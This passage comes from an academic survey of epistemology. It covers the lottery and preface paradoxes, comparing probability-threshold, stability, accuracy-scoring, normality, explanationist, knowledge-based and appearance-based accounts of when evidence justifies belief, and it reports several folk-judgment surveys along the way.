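However, rejecting conjunction closure isn't enough to avoid the contradiction. Lissia and Sprenger also derive it from modus ponens, the rule that *A* and "if *A*, then *B*" imply *B*. They read "if *A*, then *B*" as false only when *A* is true and *B* is false. On that reading, "at least one of the 300 claims is false" is equivalent to "if claim 300 is true, then at least one of the first 299 is false". The historian believes this conditional and claim 300, so she can infer that at least one of the first 299 is false. She can then use claim 299 to infer that at least one of the first 298 is false, and so on until she concludes that claim 1 is false, although it has a 0.99 probability of being true.

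With a threshold of 0.9, her first seventy conclusions are all probable enough to believe, but the seventy-first is not. The argument has the same form at that step as at the earlier ones, so a person who reasons from her beliefs without tracking probabilities could not notice that she had gone too far. Anyone who gives up closure therefore also has to say which inferences people can safely make from their beliefs.

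### Borrowing a rule from the logic of obligation

Lissia and Sprenger restrict the rules instead of abandoning them. They take the restriction from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, and motivate it with a practical version of the preface. Laura is a historian whose perfectionism is making her miserable. Her therapist, who has an excellent record, tells her to leave just one mistake in her new book. One mistake among so many claims would do little harm, so it seems she ought to include one. But each claim is an important finding, so when she considers any particular claim, it seems she ought to report it correctly. Agglomeration is the principle that if one ought to do *A* and ought to do *B*, one ought to do both. It would oblige Laura to report every claim correctly and also include a mistake, which is logically impossible.

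Lou Goble devised a logic for such conflicts in which two obligations combine only if it is permissible to fulfil both. In Lissia and Sprenger's version for belief, someone who believes *A* and believes *B* should believe their conjunction unless she already believes that the conjunction is false. The historian can therefore combine her claims into longer and longer conjunctions, but she must stop before she reaches one she disbelieves, so she never arrives at a contradiction.

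On this account, a probability above the threshold *t* is sufficient for belief but not necessary. A conjunction can be worth believing at a lower probability, as long as that probability is at least 1 − *t*. Lissia and Sprenger consider this an acceptable drawback because the account lets people reason from their beliefs by rules that do not mention probability.

The drawback looks more serious in particular cases. They prove that a person who follows their rules must either believe or disbelieve every conjunction of her beliefs, and can never suspend judgement about one. The probability that the first 150 claims in the historian's book are all true is about 0.22, and the probability that at least one is false is about 0.78. Neither reaches 0.9, so suspending judgement about whether they are all true seems natural, but the rules don't allow it.

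The lottery gives a stranger result when Lissia and Sprenger add the requirement that, if the evidence is purely statistical, nobody should believe a claim that is less likely than its negation. A person who believes of each ticket that it will lose must then believe that any group of more than 500 of the 1,000 tickets contains the winner. She believes that the winner is among tickets 1 to 501, and also that it is among tickets 500 to 1,000, but rejects the conclusion that it is ticket 500 or 501. Lissia and Sprenger accept beliefs with a probability of only 0.501 because they think belief should follow the preponderance of purely statistical evidence, but few people would consider that probability a reason to believe a claim.

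### Denying that lottery beliefs are justified

Another way to keep conjunction closure is to deny that the ticket-holder is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose. She may believe only that it will very probably lose. Sharon Ryan and Dana Nelkin defend this answer, as does Smith in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*. This answer requires giving up the threshold view, because for any threshold below 1 there is a lottery large enough that each ticket's probability of losing exceeds it.

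Ryan's reason is roughly that if someone has good reason to think at least one of a set of competing claims is false, she is not justified in believing any of them. Another common argument starts from the claim, which most philosophers accept, that a person who has only the odds to go on does not know that her ticket has lost, however large the lottery. If she can see that she doesn't know it, perhaps she shouldn't believe it either. According to *Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2018), Nelkin's argument has this general form, moving from the denial of knowledge to the denial of justification. It needs a principle that connects the two, and anyone who thinks justified beliefs can fall short of knowledge for reasons other than falsehood will examine that principle closely.

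Neither argument carries over easily to the preface. The historian's 300 claims don't compete, so Ryan's principle doesn't apply to them as it does to lottery tickets. Extending it to every set that probably contains a falsehood would be disastrous, since almost everyone has good reason to think some of her own beliefs are false. The historian's evidence for each claim is documents and testimony, which can surely give her knowledge when the claim is true.

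Someone who insists on consistency could instead reject the preface's claim that the book contains a mistake. The historian's evidence for that claim is largely statistical, drawn from other books, so perhaps she may believe only that a mistake is very likely. That may be right for Makinson's case, but evidence of a mistake need not be statistical. In Hughes's case of the million beliefs, fact-checkers tell the author that exactly one is wrong, and she may have excellent non-statistical evidence for each belief, so she can't work out which belief to give up by distrusting statistical evidence.

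### How ordinary people judge lottery beliefs

The claim that lottery beliefs are unjustified conflicts with what most people say when asked. In *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*, Turri and Friedman (2013) gave 45 participants a story about Lois, who declines to buy a lottery ticket because she doesn't want "a losing lottery ticket". The ticket is in fact a loser. When asked whether Lois knows this or only believes it, 91% said she only believes it, but 80% said she is justified in believing it.

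Their second experiment divided 143 people into three groups. All read about Ellen, who correctly concludes that her lottery ticket has lost. In one story she relies on her odds of winning, which are one in ten million. In another she hears the winning numbers on the news. In a third she hears the news and also recalls that newscasters misreport the numbers one time in ten million. Ebert and colleagues gave 269 people similar cases but asked whether the belief was justified. In their cases, the ticket-holder had one chance in 14 million of winning, and the newscaster had one chance in a million of making the relevant mistake.

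| Basis for believing that the ticket lost | Participants who call it knowledge | Participants who call it justified |
|---|---|---|
| The odds | 20% | 83% |
| A news report with a stated chance of error | 66% | 89% |
| A news report with no stated chance of error | 80% | 96% |

The knowledge figures come from Turri and Friedman, and the justification figures from Ebert and colleagues. The risk of error is the same in Turri and Friedman's first two rows, but more than three times as many people attributed knowledge when Ellen had heard the news, so probability alone can't explain the difference. Judgements about justification varied much less with the type of evidence.

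Judgments about justification did vary with the odds. In a second survey with 168 participants, Ebert and colleagues compared a raffle in which a ticket had one chance in 10,000 of winning with an imaginary lottery in which it had one chance in 10⁸⁰. The share who said the ticket-holder was justified in believing that the ticket had lost rose from 82% in the raffle to 97% in the lottery. The share who said the ticket-holder knew it had lost was 14% in the raffle and 17% in the lottery, which was not a significant difference.

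Philosophers who deny that lottery beliefs are justified could explain such answers by saying, as Jonathan Sutton suggested, that people confuse believing that a ticket has lost with believing that it has very probably lost. Ebert and colleagues tested this by asking some participants about the weaker belief first, so that they would notice the difference. Across all three kinds of evidence combined, these participants still judged the stronger belief justified in 88% of their answers, compared with 90% for the other participants. Some people may still confuse the two beliefs, but the experiment suggests that confusion is a poor explanation of the main result.

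These surveys cannot settle whether lottery beliefs are justified. Participants may have used "justified" to mean "sensible" or "excusable", which is not what epistemologists mean by it. Ebert and colleagues say that a clash with popular judgement is not in itself an objection to a theory. The surveys also asked about only one ticket at a time. Participants did not have to say whether Harry, the ticket-holder in the stories, could be justified in believing of each ticket that it had lost, or in believing that all the tickets had lost, so their answers provide no evidence about conjunction closure. The answers do make it harder for philosophers to present it as common sense that lottery beliefs are unjustified.

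### Requiring stably high probability

In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) tries to keep both conjunction closure and a link between belief and high probability. On this theory, a rational person has a strongest belief *S* and believes exactly what follows from it. Because *S* is consistent, her beliefs are consistent with one another and she can conjoin them freely. *S* must also be stable, meaning that its probability stays above one half given any new information compatible with it.

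When there are finitely many possibilities and *S* excludes some that have a positive probability, this requires each possibility that *S* leaves open to be more probable than all the excluded possibilities put together. A fair lottery fails this test. Suppose someone believes that ticket 1,000 will lose but leaves it open that ticket 1 will win. If she learns that the winner is one of these two, the probability that ticket 1,000 will lose falls to 1/2, and it must stay above 1/2. The same argument works for any ticket she might exclude, so she may not believe of any ticket that it will lose, even though each has a 0.999 probability of losing.

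The result changes if she groups the tickets. Suppose she cares only whether ticket 1 wins, and distinguishes two possibilities: ticket 1 wins (0.001) or another ticket wins (0.999). The second is more probable, so she may believe that ticket 1 will lose. If she then asks which of the 1,000 tickets will win, she has to give up that belief, although she has learned nothing new about the lottery. Lissia and Sprenger object to this dependence on how a person divides up the possibilities. It is especially awkward for evidentialists, because two people with the same evidence could be justified in believing different things only because they are interested in different questions. An evidentialist could reply that evidence supports claims only relative to a question, but Feldman and Conee's formula doesn't include that condition.

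Grouping matters just as much in the preface. If the historian considers only how many mistakes her book contains, the strongest stable claim is that it contains at most six. This claim has a probability of about 0.97, and each number from zero to six is more probable than all the numbers above six together. But it doesn't imply that any particular statement in the book is true. If she distinguishes every combination of true and false claims, the strongest claim she may believe is that at least one of the 300 is true. Lissia and Sprenger agree with earlier critics that a theory is unsatisfactory if it implies that the author doesn't believe the specific claims in her own book.

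The theory still has defenders. In *Probability of Guilt*, Günther (2025) applies it to trials. He argues that a court should find a defendant guilty exactly when it is rational for the person judging the facts to believe the defendant is guilty. He explains rational belief in terms of stability and uses this account to deal with purely statistical evidence. In trials too, whether a belief in guilt is stable can depend on which possibilities the court distinguishes.

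### Testing for accuracy instead of consistency

Easwaran and Fitelson instead ask why inconsistency should be a fault at all. Fitelson, in *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, describes logical consistency as the traditional coherence requirement on belief. Their replacement for this requirement starts from the idea that beliefs should be true. Easwaran supposes that a person gains *R* points for each true belief and loses *W* points for each false one, where *W* is at least as large as *R*. She scores nothing for claims she doesn't believe. A set of beliefs is incoherent if some alternative set would score at least as high in every possible situation and higher in at least one.

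Believing both a claim and its negation always scores *R* − *W*. If a false belief loses more points than a true one gains, this is a certain loss, and believing neither would be better. Believing that each of the three burglary suspects is innocent always scores 2*R* − *W*. If *W* is less than 2*R*, this is a certain gain, so giving up all three beliefs would be a mistake.

The threshold rule can also be stated in terms of scores. When *n* beliefs cannot all be true, their total score is at most (*n* − 1)*R* − *W*, so they are certain to lose points if *W* is more than (*n* − 1)*R*. Easwaran shows that believing a claim has a positive expected score exactly when the claim's probability is above *W*/(*R* + *W*). If we use that value as the threshold, *W* is more than (*n* − 1)*R* exactly when the threshold is above (*n* − 1)/*n*.

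Anyone who believes exactly the claims above this threshold is therefore coherent, as long as every possible situation has some positive probability. An alternative that did at least as well in every situation and better in some would have a higher expected score than her beliefs, but theirs is already the highest possible. For example, the threshold is 0.9 when a false belief is nine times as bad as a true belief is good. With those values, each of the historian's 300 claims has an expected score of 0.9*R*, and the preface has an expected score of about 0.5*R*, for a total of about 270*R*. Logic guarantees that at least one of these beliefs is false, but dropping any one of them would lower her expected score.

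Someone can pass the test without having evidence for her beliefs. Suppose she decides on a whim that ticket 7 will win and believes everything that would be true if it did. No other set of beliefs would score higher if ticket 7 won, so hers are coherent. Easwaran accepts that rationality may require more than coherence. In *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)*, Fitelson argues that the accuracy requirement follows from an evidential requirement on belief. If so, people who respect their evidence will pass the test, but so may some who don't.

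A defender of consistency can object to the scoring. Easwaran adds up the scores of individual beliefs, so 300 truths can easily outweigh one falsehood. Someone who thinks a set of beliefs fails if they cannot all be true will reject this method. Easwaran discusses adding as a substantive assumption, and any use of the test to show that global consistency is unimportant relies on it. Still, the defender has to explain why consistency matters beyond the truth of the individual beliefs. The historian could make her beliefs consistent by deleting the preface, but that would not make any claim in the book more accurate.

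### Requiring coherence of credences only

In a 2004 book, David Christensen argues that logic constrains credences rather than beliefs. The historian's credences, 0.99 in each claim and about 0.05 in their conjunction, obey the laws of probability, as they should. The ticket-holder has a credence of 0.999 that each ticket will lose and 0 that all of them will. Neither person has made a mistake about how the claims are related. On this view, also requiring their beliefs to be consistent would only hide the differences in confidence that explain why they don't believe the conjunction.

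Richard Jeffrey went further and denied that epistemology needs a notion of belief besides credence. Lissia and Sprenger reply that people reason from claims they take to be true, and often have to decide what to do when precise credences are hard to obtain. Easwaran doubts that credences are more basic than beliefs. If credences are dispositions to bet, people don't always have them, and it is unclear why real people's credences should be infinitely precise. He proposes treating beliefs as the real states and probabilities as a mathematical summary of them. On this view, the historian's probabilities show that her beliefs are coherent, but they need not correspond to anything in her head.

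An evidentialist could adopt Christensen's view by saying that evidence justifies credences and leaving belief out of the formula. She would then have no incompatible attitudes to explain in the lottery case. But Feldman and Conee meant their formula to specify when belief, disbelief and suspension are justified. To recover those verdicts, she would have to say what makes a credence high enough for belief, and any fixed threshold below 1 would bring back a set of beliefs that cannot all be true.

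## Measuring support without probabilities: normality, explanation, knowledge and appearance

A probability threshold below 1 lets evidence support beliefs that cannot all be true, and each way of avoiding that result has a drawback. Some philosophers conclude that high probability is the wrong measure of support. They appeal instead to what would be normal given the evidence, what best explains it, or how things seem to a person. Others keep probability but change what counts as evidence.

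| Account | Evidence supports a claim when | Can it support a claim and its negation? | Can it support a larger inconsistent set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normality | the claim is true in all the most normal situations where the evidence holds | No | No |
| Best explanation | the claim belongs to the best explanation of the evidence or follows from it | No | No, though some versions lose this guarantee |
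| Evidence as knowledge, with a threshold | the claim is probable enough given what the person knows | No | Yes |
| Appearance | the claim seems true and nothing defeats it | Only if conflicting appearances fail to defeat each other | Yes, on a common view of defeat |

### What would be normal

Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be*, imagines a computer that picks its background colour at random whenever it starts, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and blue otherwise. The owner, who knows this, turns the computer on and leaves the room. Bruce, who doesn't know this, walks in and sees a blue screen. On the owner's evidence, the probability that the screen is blue is 0.999999. On Bruce's evidence it is lower, because the chance of hallucination, colour blindness or odd lighting is small but greater than one in a million. Yet Bruce can say that the screen is blue, while the owner ought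 to say that it almost certainly is, or go and look.

Smith's explanation is that their mistakes would differ in kind. If Bruce seems to see blue and the screen is red, something must have gone wrong with his eyes or the lighting. If the owner is mistaken, one number came up instead of another and there is nothing more to explain. Evidence gives a claim normic support when, given the evidence, it would be abnormal for the claim to be false and its falsity would call for special explanation. Something can be normal in this sense without being frequent. It can be true that Tim would normally be home by six even if roadworks have delayed him every day for weeks.

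To make this exact, rank possible situations by how little explanation they call for. Assume that whenever a body of evidence *E* could be true, some of the situations where it is true are at least as normal as all the others. *E* normically supports *P* if *P* is true in every one of these most normal *E*-situations. Two results follow:

- **Conjunction closure.** Suppose *E* supports each of *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ. Each is true in every most normal *E*-situation, so their conjunction is too, and *E* supports the conjunction.
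- **Consistency.** There is at least one most normal *E*-situation, and everything *E* supports is true in it. So all the claims that *E* supports can be true together, and *E* never supports both *P* and not-*P*.

The guarantee of consistency holds for sets of any size, whereas the threshold view provides it only for small sets. The evidence must itself be consistent, because inconsistent evidence would normally support every claim, as Littlejohn and Dutant (2020) point out in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*.

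In the lottery, a win for ticket 1 needs no more explanation than a win for ticket 2. So for each of the 1,000 tickets, the most normal situations that fit the ticket-holder's evidence include some where that ticket wins. "Ticket 7 will lose" is false in some of these situations, so her evidence doesn't support it, however many tickets there are. Her evidence does support "exactly one ticket will win", which is true in all of them.

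Smith's account gives a less comfortable result for the preface. Mistakes in other people's books do not support the claim that the historian's book contains one, because nothing would need explaining if all her checks had worked. Her evidence does support each of her 300 claims, so it also supports the claim that the whole book is free of mistakes, which has a probability of only about 0.05. Smith's example is a party whose fifty guests have all accepted, each with an independent 90% chance of coming. On this account, the host's evidence supports "everyone will come", although the chance of that is about one in two hundred.

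Smith at first proposed normic support only as a necessary condition for justification. He considered also requiring a minimum probability, which would block these results but give up conjunction closure. *The Hardest Paradox for Closure* treats normic support as sufficient too, and concedes that the result in the preface case is a serious drawback. In its defence, Smith says it would be odd for the host to say of each guest that he or she will come, and then refuse to say that they all will. A host who starts worrying about colds and car accidents will also hedge about the individual guests.

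The account also depends on judgements about what calls for explanation, and these can mislead. Suppose Sue buys one ticket every year in a lottery with 100 tickets. Many people think they can know that she won't win fifty years in a row, but not that she will lose a single lottery with 10¹⁰⁰ tickets, although the odds are the same. Fifty wins in a row would make people suspect that the lottery was rigged. Smith attributes the difference to a bias against patterned outcomes, since fifty wins for Sue is just one of 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely sequences. But if a strong sense that something needs explaining can come from bias, we need a way to tell when it does, and Smith deliberately leaves the full theory of normality open.

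*Knowledge from Probability* (2021) instead derives the ordering of situations from their probabilities. This account can still treat the outcomes of a fair lottery as equally normal, because they are equally likely, but it gives up Smith's separation of normality from likelihood. In *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge*, McGlynn rejects Smith's account altogether and defends the older view that justification requires only a high enough probability.

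### Two witnesses and degrees of normality

Anna's report on its own normically supports the claim that the light was red. If it wasn't, she must have misseen it, misremembered it or lied. Ben's report on its own supports the opposite claim in the same way. Once the juror has both reports, one of them is false in every situation that fits her evidence. If a false report from Anna would need exactly as much explanation as one from Ben, the most normal situations include some in which the light was red and some in which it wasn't. The evidence then supports neither claim, and the juror should suspend judgement.

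According to Smith, when one body of evidence supports *P* and another supports not-*P*, the second removes the first's support for *P* if and only if it supports not-*P* at least as strongly. Smith assumes that the two bodies of evidence are equally normal and interact only through their conflict over *P*. Support for a claim is stronger the further one has to go from the most normal situations to reach one in which the claim is false.

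These degrees obey the axioms of ranking theory, Wolfgang Spohn's graded alternative to probability. A positive ranking function *r* gives every claim a whole number or infinity. Logical truths get infinity, contradictions get 0, and

*r*(*P* and *Q*) = the smaller of *r*(*P*) and *r*(*Q*).

Because "*P* and not-*P*" is a contradiction, at least one of *r*(*P*) and *r*(not-*P*) must be 0, so evidence cannot support both. By the same reasoning, every inconsistent set has a member with rank 0. A conjunction is as well supported as the weakest of its parts, but it can be much less probable than any of them.

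Ranks combine by addition and subtraction, whereas odds combine by multiplication. If Anna's report alone supports "red" to degree 2 and Ben's alone supports "not red" to degree 1, then under Smith's conditions the two reports together support "red" to degree 1. This can differ from the probabilistic result, which favours Anna's report if Ben is wrong more often. Even if Ben makes more mistakes, it doesn't follow that his mistakes need less explanation. If the witnesses differ only in how often they are wrong, the normic account may still require the juror to suspend judgment. If Ben had the sun in his eyes, his mistake would be easier to explain than Anna's, and the juror could believe her.

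### A reliable report that one claim is false

Smith's treatment of the lottery and the preface depends on the claim that purely statistical evidence doesn't justify belief. Backes (2017), in *A bitter pill for closure*, and Francesco Praolini have devised cases like that of the author with a million beliefs, where this claim doesn't help because the evidence of a mistake isn't merely statistical. In Praolini's case, an author sends a book of 100 independent, well-supported claims to the Perfectly Omniscient Press. Its referee, who is never wrong and never lies, reports that exactly one of the claims is false. In Backes's case, a man learns that someone slipped him a pill that made a small proportion of his justified beliefs from a certain period false.

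Praolini and Backes think it absurd that such news would destroy the justification for every belief concerned, since the book in Praolini's example could contain almost everything its author believes. But if the author is still justified in believing both the referee's report and every claim in the book, conjunction closure would justify him in believing a contradiction. Backes concludes that closure fails. Praolini thinks that either closure fails or only true beliefs can be justified. If only true beliefs can be justified, the author was never justified in believing all 100 claims.

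Smith replies that the report destroys the justification for some of the claims but not for the others. In his example, a party guest trying to impress a primatologist tells her that bonobos can recognise themselves in mirrors, which he read in an encyclopedia, and that Madagascar once had lemurs larger than humans, which he read in a newspaper. He adds that the Barbary macaque is the only tailless Old World monkey, which he heard in conversation. She says that something he just said is wrong, but someone leads her away before she can explain. Smith thinks the guest may suspend judgement on all three claims, or may keep the two with better sources and give up only the one about the macaque.

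The ordering of situations gives this result. Suppose the guest's evidence supports the three claims to degrees 3, 2 and 1. In the most normal situations where at least one of them is false, only the claim about the macaque is false. Once he learns that there is a mistake, these become the most normal situations compatible with his evidence, and the other two claims are true in all of them. The degrees fall to 2, 1 and 0. In general, every claim loses as much support as the weakest had, so only the weakest claims lose all of it. Smith calls this the principle of differential defeat.

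Smith's account faces a problem again when the claims are equally well supported, because then they all lose their support together. Suppose this is true of the historian's 300 claims, and the omniscient referee tells her that exactly one is false. Before the report, each claim had a probability of 0.99, so she could expect about three mistakes. Afterwards, each has a probability of 299/300, or about 0.997. On Smith's account, she must give up all 300 beliefs, even though the report makes each of them more probable.

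Praolini makes a similar objection, that finding only one mistake is good news. Smith answers that it is good news only to someone who expected more, and that a defender of closure already holds that the author was justified in expecting none. The answer is consistent, but it relies on the same consequence that made closure look implausible in the preface case. Smith also compares the case to a shelf of cereal boxes, one of which is known to be empty. He finds it plausible that, without picking up a box, nobody could be justified in believing that it contains cereal. That seems right for three boxes, but with 300, many people would say that the box in front of them contains cereal.

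Littlejohn and Dutant illustrate the difficulty with an eye exam. A patient reads out the letters and numbers on a long series of slides. They all look clear to her, and she thinks she has read them correctly until the doctor tells her that she made one mistake. She can't tell which slide it was. If a mistake about one particular slide would be more normal than a mistake about any other, only her belief about that slide loses its justification. But then two beliefs that look equally good to her would differ in justification because of something she can't detect, and many philosophers reject the view that justified beliefs must be true because it has this kind of result. If instead all the possible mistakes are equally normal, all her beliefs about particular slides lose their justification, though she may still justifiably believe that she got all but one right.

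They argue that this second option undermines one of the main attractions of normic support. Suppose that 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. Smith can explain why this statistic doesn't justify believing that a particular prisoner took part, while an eyewitness's testimony would. Now suppose that a judge has convicted many people on good evidence, and a reliable informant reveals that one of them was innocent. If the convictions were equally well supported, the judge is no longer justified in believing that any particular convict is guilty, which puts her in the same position as someone who knows only the proportion of guilty prisoners in the yard.

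Smith replies that a real judge's cases would differ in strength, and that even letters on an eye chart are not equally easy to confuse. This gives a sensible result for the judge, who should doubt her weakest cases first. The reply helps less with Littlejohn and Dutant's broader worry about ordinary sources. Everyone knows that even a good newspaper prints some mistakes its readers will never spot. If that knowledge normally supports the claim that some of today's stories are wrong, and a reader has no reason to trust one story less than another, then she isn't justified in believing any of them.

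They also consider relativising the account so that only evidence relevant to a claim counts in assessing it. The doctor's report would then be irrelevant to each slide on its own, and the patient could keep all her beliefs. However, this would allow her justified beliefs to be inconsistent and invalidate even the principle that anyone justified in believing "*P* and *Q*" is justified in believing *P*.

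Backes, in *Normalcy, justification, and the easy-defeat problem*, objects that normality-based accounts let seemingly insignificant evidence defeat beliefs too easily. In one of his cases, Helen, who is allergic to peanuts, buys a brownie labelled "peanut free" and then reads that a supplier has mistakenly sold one bag of contaminated flour. In another, she owns an apartment in New York and reads that a fire has gutted an apartment there. Smith denies that the second report defeats her belief that she still has an apartment. If she knows that hers has sprinklers and safe wiring, it would be more normal for the fire to have been somewhere less well protected.

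He accepts Backes's description of the brownie case and says that Helen should give up her belief that the brownie is safe. He points out that she would be wise not to eat it, but that is weak evidence about what she should believe, since a severe allergy is a reason to avoid even small risks. His better argument is that if she could still believe the brownie safe, she could believe the same of every baked good in the city, and closure would then justify her in believing that none of them contained the contaminated flour. But this argument gives a reason to abandon her belief only to someone who already accepts closure.

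Even where the account keeps beliefs consistent, it allows some combinations that seem irrational. Suppose someone's evidence supports "the wall is red" but not "I know that the wall is red". Then in some of the most normal situations that fit her evidence, the wall is red and she doesn't know it. If she learns that she doesn't know it, these become the most normal situations left, and her evidence supports both "the wall is red" and "I don't know that the wall is red". Both could be true, but it would be very strange to believe both. Smith could avoid this by holding that evidence that supports a claim always supports that one knows it too. Littlejohn and Dutant think that is too strong, because someone who glances quickly at a clock without markings can learn roughly where the hand is without her evidence supporting any view about exactly how much she knows.

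Philosophers disagree about whether a theory should rule out inconsistent beliefs. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, argues that it can be rational to believe a set of claims one knows to be inconsistent. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the preface paradox*, argues that in the preface paradox, at least, no rational beliefs are really inconsistent.

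### What would best explain the evidence

Explanationists hold that justification depends on how well a claim helps explain a person's evidence. Syndicate's *A Theory of Evidence and Well-Founded Belief*, a symposium on a book by Kevin McCain, sets out a detailed version. According to McCain, someone who has considered a claim is justified in believing it exactly when it is part of the best explanation she has available for her evidence, or is available to her as a logical consequence of that explanation. For example, if she seems to see two birds and two squirrels on the deck, the best explanation is probably that they are there, and it follows that there are four animals on the deck. If neither the claim nor its negation meets this condition, she is justified in withholding judgement.

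Everything that a consistent explanation implies can be true together. So if all of a person's justified beliefs follow from one consistent explanation, they are consistent however many there are. In the lottery, the best explanation of the ticket-holder's evidence is that the lottery is fair and has 1,000 tickets. This explanation doesn't imply that any particular ticket will lose.

McCain later replaced logical consequences with explanatory ones. A claim also counts as justified if the best explanation would explain its truth better than its falsity. This threatens the guarantee. If the fact that only one of 1,000 tickets wins would explain ticket 7's losing better than its winning, it would do the same for every other ticket. The ticket-holder would again be justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose. An explanationist can avoid this by denying that odds explain why a particular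 ticket loses, but that requires a theory of explanation in addition to the rule that we should prefer the best explanation.

In the case of Anna and Ben, two explanations of the juror's evidence seem equally good. Either the light was red and Ben made a mistake, or it was not red and Anna did. Neither is *the* best explanation, so the juror should withhold judgement about the light. But both imply that one of the witnesses made a mistake, so she should not withhold judgement about that. McCain can accommodate this if the more general explanation, that one of the witnesses was wrong, is better than either specific one.

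Brian Cutter and Philip Swenson show in the same symposium that general explanations raise a further problem. Suppose three explanations exhaust the possibilities and have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The first includes the claim *p*, and the other two include not-*p*. Although *p* is part of the most probable single explanation, it is probably false. McCain can exclude *p* by requiring the best explanation to be good enough as well as better than its rivals. But Cutter and Swenson think the evidence also justifies believing not-*p*, whose probability is 0.66. The explanation "the second or the third is true" would imply not-*p*, but "the first or the second is true" is more probable, at 0.67, and doesn't imply it.

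McCain gives several replies. One is that the probabilities are part of the person's evidence, so the best explanation of her total evidence must account for not-*p* being 66% likely. Another is that explanationists should deny that the case is possible, because it assumes that the best explanation of someone's total evidence can be improbable even when she knows that one of the candidate explanations is true. This second reply is hard to accept, since any detective with several plausible suspects seems to be in that position.

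Cutter and Swenson propose to count the support that a claim gets from every competing explanation. Let *G*(*E*ᵢ) be how good explanation *E*ᵢ is, measured by the confidence it deserves, and let *S*(*p*, *E*ᵢ) be how strongly it supports *p*. Then

confidence in *p* = *S*(*p*, *E*₁)*G*(*E*₁) + … + *S*(*p*, *E*ₙ)*G*(*E*ₙ).

They note that this has the same form as the theorem of total probability, so it behaves like a theory of probability when combined with a threshold for belief. If 0.66 is enough for belief, the person may reject each of the three explanations, since their negations have probabilities of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.67. But she knows that one of the three is true, so she would have inconsistent beliefs, like the detective who could believe each of three suspects innocent. To avoid this, a theory has to give the single best explanation a special role, as McCain does, or raise the threshold,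 which only excludes the smaller inconsistent sets.

Syndicate's *Coherence and Justification* discusses a version by Ted Poston that compares whole systems of belief. A claim is justified if it belongs to a sufficiently good explanatory system that is better than every relevant competitor. Systems are better if they are simpler, explain more and disturb fewer background beliefs. Two competing systems can't each be better than the other, and if they tie, neither is better, so neither justifies belief.

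Poston makes an exception by distinguishing two kinds of tie. If someone has evidence on both sides and it balances, she should suspend judgement. If she has no evidence either way, a belief she already holds has some merit just because she holds it. He has in mind basic assumptions, such as that memory is reliable, rather than beliefs about things like the colour of a traffic light.

This exception may be unstable. Thomas Dabay imagines someone who builds an equally coherent system on very different basic assumptions, such as that everything has a purpose. Dabay argues that once Poston learns of this rival, he has evidence that counts equally against both systems, so the tie between them is no longer due to a lack of evidence. He must then ignore the rival, find another reason to prefer his own system, or stop believing. Georgi Gardiner objects that a belief justified without evidence would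 lose its justification as soon as a little evidence arrived.

Smith and the explanationists agree that eyewitness testimony can justify a belief when statistical evidence that makes the belief more probable cannot. Their accounts are similar, since Smith measures abnormality by the need for explanation. But he asks what would need explaining if the claim were false, while the explanationist McCain asks whether the claim helps to explain the evidence. *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* (2019) argues that an explanationist solution is better by Smith's own standards for choosing between theories.

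### What a person knows

Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of exactly what she knows. Nobody can know something false, so every item of evidence is true, and true claims cannot contradict one another. On this view, a person's evidence can never include both "the light was red" and "the light was not red". The assumption in Smith's consistency proof, that the evidence could be true, therefore always holds.

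Consistent evidence can support inconsistent beliefs. The ticket-holder knows the odds, and with a threshold of 0.99 those odds support believing of each ticket that it will lose. Williamson's thesis specifies what the evidence is, so it has to be combined with a measure of what that evidence supports.

The juror who has heard both witnesses knows that Anna said one thing and Ben another, and she can use those facts to calculate the probability that the light was red. But suppose Anna spoke first and was right, and the juror came to know from her that the light was red. That claim then became part of her evidence, with a probability of 1. Updating by Bayes's theorem never lowers a probability of 1, so Ben's report could not lower it while the claim remained in her evidence. To get the natural result, that his report does lower it, one has to say that hearing Ben destroys her knowledge. Her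 evidence then loses one item as it gains another, and how the conflict is settled depends on a theory of when people lose knowledge.

Smith objects that the thesis gives the wrong account of Bruce and the computer. If Bruce knows that the screen is blue, its being blue is part of his evidence and has a probability of 1, higher than the owner's 0.999999. But this higher probability cannot explain why Bruce knows and the owner doesn't, because it depends on his already knowing. Smith also changes the case so that the screen is red and Bruce is hallucinating. Bruce then doesn't know that the screen is blue, so his evidence is at most that it looks blue to him. The owner's belief would be more probable than Bruce's, yet Bruce's still seems to be the justified one. Someone who accepts Williamson's thesis can answer that Bruce has only an excuse for his belief, not a justification, or that a more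 probable belief need not be more justified.

Jonathan Sutton defends a stronger thesis, that only knowledge is justified belief. This guarantees that justified beliefs are consistent, since all of them are true. In the eye exam, the patient's one false belief was never justified, and the doctor's report creates no inconsistency among the others, but she can't tell which of her beliefs is the unjustified one. Simion (2025) offers a recent defence of knowledge-based accounts of evidence and justified belief in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*. Versions that require something weaker than knowledge can lose the guarantee of consistency.

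### How things seem

Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, the view that if something seems true to a person, she is justified in believing it unless she has a defeater, meaning a reason that removes the justification. This explains how perception, memory and intuition can justify beliefs without a prior argument that they are reliable, but appearances can conflict.

In the waterfall illusion, a person watches a waterfall for a minute or so and then looks at the rocks beside it. The rocks seem to drift upwards, but they also seem to stay where they are. Many people find it natural to say that the rocks appear both to move and not to move. If every appearance justified the corresponding belief, the person would be justified in believing a contradiction.

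A phenomenal conservative can reply that each appearance defeats the other. The person also knows that rocks don't drift upwards, which favours the appearance that they are still. She has some initial reason to believe that they are moving, but all things considered, she is justified only in believing that they are not. The same reply works for the juror. Anna's report may make it seem that the light was red, and Ben's that it wasn't, but if the two appearances are equally strong and neither has other support, they cancel out.

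The reply works less well for larger sets, as Littlejohn and Dutant's eye exam shows. Each letter seemed clear to the patient, but a doctor who seems trustworthy reports that one of the answers was wrong, without saying which. She also gives no reason to think that the patient was bad at reading any particular slide. On a natural view of defeat, her report doesn't defeat any of the patient's beliefs about the letters, and none of those beliefs alone defeats the report, so the patient is justified in believing each answer and also in believing that one of them is wrong.

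A phenomenal conservative could instead say that any set of appearances defeats its own members once the person sees that they cannot all be true. That would restore consistency in the eye exam, but she would have to either give up her beliefs about all the slides or find some that seemed less clear than the rest, the same options that Smith faced.
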